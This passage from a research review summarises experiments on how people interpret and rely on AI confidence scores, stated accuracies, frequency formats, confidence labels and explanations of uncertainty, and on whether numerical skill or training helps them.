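In *Explainability Pitfalls*, an earlier short paper about the same study, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) call this kind of effect a pitfall, meaning a harm the designer didn't intend. They warn that a dishonest designer could also cause it deliberately by displaying manipulated numbers to win trust.

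### What people think "confidence" means

People may misunderstand what a confidence score of 85% measures, even though it looks much more familiar than a Q-value. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of answers with confidence scores. Some thought the percentage was the chance the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the AI had already double-checked the answer, so the user wouldn't need to.

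Several people switched between these meanings within a single interview. Most of them still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because percentages seemed more exact.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but someone who reads 85% as "already checked" has much less reason to look for mistakes than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

### A stated accuracy of 50%

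People can also misjudge a number whose meaning is clear. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers had invented the others. Each version of the display was shown to 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for correct answers. The AI classified 87% of the reviews correctly.

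People without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Seeing the AI's recommendation raised this to 61.9%. Seeing the recommendation with a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate raised it to 74.6%.

Lai and Tan then gave other groups false figures of 70%, 60% or 50%, while the recommendations stayed the same. People followed the advice less as the stated accuracy fell, but the decline was small. Even those who read that the AI was 50% accurate, the same as a coin flip on a question with two possible answers, followed it significantly more than people who saw no figure.

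Someone who is only guessing loses nothing by following a coin flip, so accepting the advice wasn't foolish. It is harder to explain why the accuracy figure made people accept the advice more often. They may have taken any stated accuracy as a sign that somebody had tested the system. Highlighting random words in the review also made people follow the AI more, which suggests that extra detail can persuade people regardless of its content.

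Lai and Tan added a frequency to the 50% and 60% accuracy statements for two further groups. One group read that the AI was about 50% accurate, in other words right in 5 cases out of 10. The share of recommendations these groups followed was about 10% lower than with the percentage alone (p < 0.001) and no longer differed significantly from the share among people who saw no figure. The frequency may have made the accuracy easier to grasp, but the longer statement also stated the low accuracy twice, so repetition could explain part of the effect.

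Participants' accuracy also fell by about 7% when they saw the frequency, because they responded more sensibly to a false statement of the AI's accuracy. The AI was actually right 87% of the time.

The same figure for the whole model appeared beside every review, so it couldn't show anyone which recommendations to reject.

### Percentages and frequencies for single cases

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested frequencies that varied from case to case. After basic training in the warning signs, 50 participants judged whether each of 15 photographs of skin showed cancer or a harmless mole. For each photograph, they gave a first answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer and rating, without learning whether they were right. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 photographs.

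Each participant saw one of four displays. For the same photograph, the confidence information might be:

- nothing;
- the model's original percentage, such as 82;
- a calibrated percentage, such as 72;
- a frequency based on the calibrated percentage, stating that the AI would call 72 out of 100 similar photographs benign and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

People who saw the frequency switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher (p < 0.001). In the other three groups, switching was not significantly related to confidence.

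This is the best evidence here for frequencies, but the wording may not fully explain the result. The last number in the frequency display is the calibrated confidence multiplied by itself. As confidence rises from 60% to 90%, that number rises from 36 to 81, a change of 45 points instead of 30. The display therefore made the differences between cases look larger. Each group also had only about a dozen people, and the test appears to treat every disagreement as independent, although many came from the same people.

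Switching also depended on confidence when income predictions used the wording "N times out of 10." But people in other experiments have responded to ordinary percentages, so the frequency wording isn't essential.

Seeing the frequency didn't make people less likely to follow wrong advice. The table shows how often participants gave up a correct first answer when the AI disagreed with it.

| Display | Switched to the wrong answer |
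|---|---|
| No number | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Original percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.722). The published counts imply that the four groups together switched in 154 of 289 disagreements when the AI was right and in 46 of 86 when it was wrong. Both rates are 53%, so participants showed no ability to tell when to switch. Their final answers agreed with correct advice 77% of the time, and error recovery was 27%.

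Paying attention to confidence didn't help, partly because anyone who followed the AI's most confident recommendations would also have followed two of its three mistakes. The AI classified one cancer as benign with an original confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had correctly identified the cancer before seeing the advice. Another mistake had a confidence of 82%.

### After a first answer

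In Cao and colleagues' study, participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, and when the AI agreed with them, they changed their answer in only 6 of 375 cases. Agreement made most of them more confident, even when they and the AI were both wrong. In those cases, confidence rose by 13 points among people shown no number and by 10 points among people shown the original percentage, but fell by 2.5 points among people shown the frequency. The frequency may therefore prevent some false reassurance, which could matter if lower confidence leads a person to seek a second opinion.

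Participants' first answer was "cancer" in 59% of cases, although only 3 of the 15 photographs showed a cancer. Their odds of switching away from "cancer" were less than half their odds of switching away from "benign". This caution is reasonable if missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, but the experiment scored both mistakes equally.

Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first leads to better reliance than seeing the advice immediately.

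### Labels, percentages and sources in a chatbot

In everyday use, the advice may be a chatbot's answer that expresses confidence in words instead of a number. Warren and colleagues followed their chatbot interviews with a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of them, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information online or read the sources the chatbot provided.

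The researchers also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults in June 2025. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, correctly or incorrectly. The answer came with one of these displays:

- no indicator;
- a label for high or low confidence;
- the same label in a more noticeable speech bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
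- source icons;
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

High confidence slightly raised people's ratings of the answer's accuracy, from 3.62 to 3.77 on a scale of 1 to 5. The effect didn't differ measurably between right and wrong answers, so high confidence made mistakes look a little more accurate too. People trusted answers with labels slightly more than answers with percentages, but that doesn't make labels better, because people should trust wrong answers less.

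Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Among participants shown any confidence display, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by an average of 0.45 if it was right.

The experiment had enough participants to detect very small effects, and the effects it found were small. But the earlier experiments suggest that people respond to a score mainly by comparing it with other scores, and participants here couldn't do that because each saw only one answer. They also gave ratings rather than making decisions, so a display might still influence what people do with an answer.

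Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which opening an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." affected both reliance and trust, though the results depended heavily on the exact phrase. People also disagree about what probability "very confident" means.

There is even less evidence about graphics. Experiments have tested colour shading for class probabilities and curves for predicted rents, but they compared these with displays that left out the uncertainty, so they can't show whether a picture works better than a percentage with the same information.

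### Explaining why the AI is unsure

A percentage shows how unsure a model is, but not why. If people knew the reason, they could check it themselves. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a way to produce such reasons for an AI that checks claims against documents. Software first finds pieces of text in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict and affect the model's certainty. A language model then describes how these agreements and conflicts raise or lower its certainty.

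In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on 208 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two documents they could open. One group got no explanation, only a sentence repeating the percentage. The second group read an explanation of the verdict, and the third read an explanation of the model's certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The table shows how often they used the verdict.

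| | Percentage alone | With reasons for the verdict | With reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| AI wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| High certainty | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Low certainty | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict (p = 0.164), whether the AI was right or wrong. Explaining the doubt reduced the use of wrong verdicts by 3.4 percentage points compared with the percentage alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The number itself did affect reliance, since participants in all groups used verdicts with high certainty more often than those with low certainty (62.6% against 46.5%).

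The explanations may have had a benefit that didn't show up because people could check the documents themselves. Of the people who saw only the percentage, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who read why the AI was unsure. Those who saw only the percentage may have found the conflicts on their own. Explanations might make more difference when the evidence is hard to reach.

The explanations were also hard to read. For example, the AI rated the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had spent building it "False", with 31% certainty. The explanation listed a conflict with the evidence, which raised the AI's certainty, and two matching phrases, which lowered it. One participant in this group found some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

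The 31% is confusing as well. The researchers calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If they subtracted the entropy from 1, a certainty of 31% would correspond to a probability of about 82% for "False". But a person who understood percentages well could have read the 31% as the chance that "False" was right, inferred a 69% chance for "True", and wrongly concluded that "True" was the better answer.

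The experiment also doesn't show what happens when certainty is a useful guide, because the researchers chose claims for which high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, reprints this experiment, so it isn't a second test.

### Does numerical skill protect people?

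The 2020 experiment with animals and crowds provided weak evidence that people who are good at mathematics cope better with wrong recommendations. None of the newer studies in this section repeats that comparison, and the closest result seems to suggest the opposite.

Cao and colleagues asked participants to rate their familiarity with probability and statistics from 1 to 5. Each extra point more than doubled the odds of switching to the AI's answer (p = 0.010). Each extra year of age raised the odds by about 6%. Gender, familiarity with AI and trust in AI didn't significantly improve predictions of who would switch.

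The people who knew more statistics weren't necessarily more gullible. When a participant and the AI disagreed, the AI was right in 77% of cases, so switching was usually the better choice. In the 2020 experiment, half of the recommendations were wrong, so scepticism was justified more often. People with numerical skill may have made sensible choices in both experiments, but we can't tell, because the analysis of the skin photographs doesn't separate switching to right advice from switching to wrong advice.

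The analysis was also exploratory, and the group was small, well educated and young, with an average age of 26, so a few older participants could have produced much of the age effect. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and the 2020 experiment had shown that self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test.

Knowing about AI did not clearly make people in the robot study less drawn to numbers. The students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about twice those of people without an AI background. However, the two groups came from different places, and an AI course isn't a test of numerical skill. A good replication of the 2020 result would use a validated test of numerical skill, show the scores to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and report right and wrong recommendations separately.

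### What training has achieved

Ehsan and Riedl propose teaching users to recognise misleading explanations, partly through simulation exercises, but they leave open whether this would work. Their own study gives some reason to doubt it, because very few of the students guessed what the numbers were, even though they had recently taken exams on reinforcement learning, the field that Q-values come from.

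Short instructions have also had limited success. In the skin experiment, the training material mentioned that about one in five Americans develops skin cancer, but participants still suspected cancer in most of the photographs. In the experiment with city photographs, a warning about misleading scores didn't significantly improve people's accuracy.

Longer practice with immediate feedback worked better in the 2026 dot experiment, but people learned to correct the scores of only one AI. That correction would mislead them with an AI whose scores were accurate. Training for everyday users would probably have to start by explaining what the percentage refers to, since chatbot users disagree about that, and then let them practise on both right and wrong recommendations.
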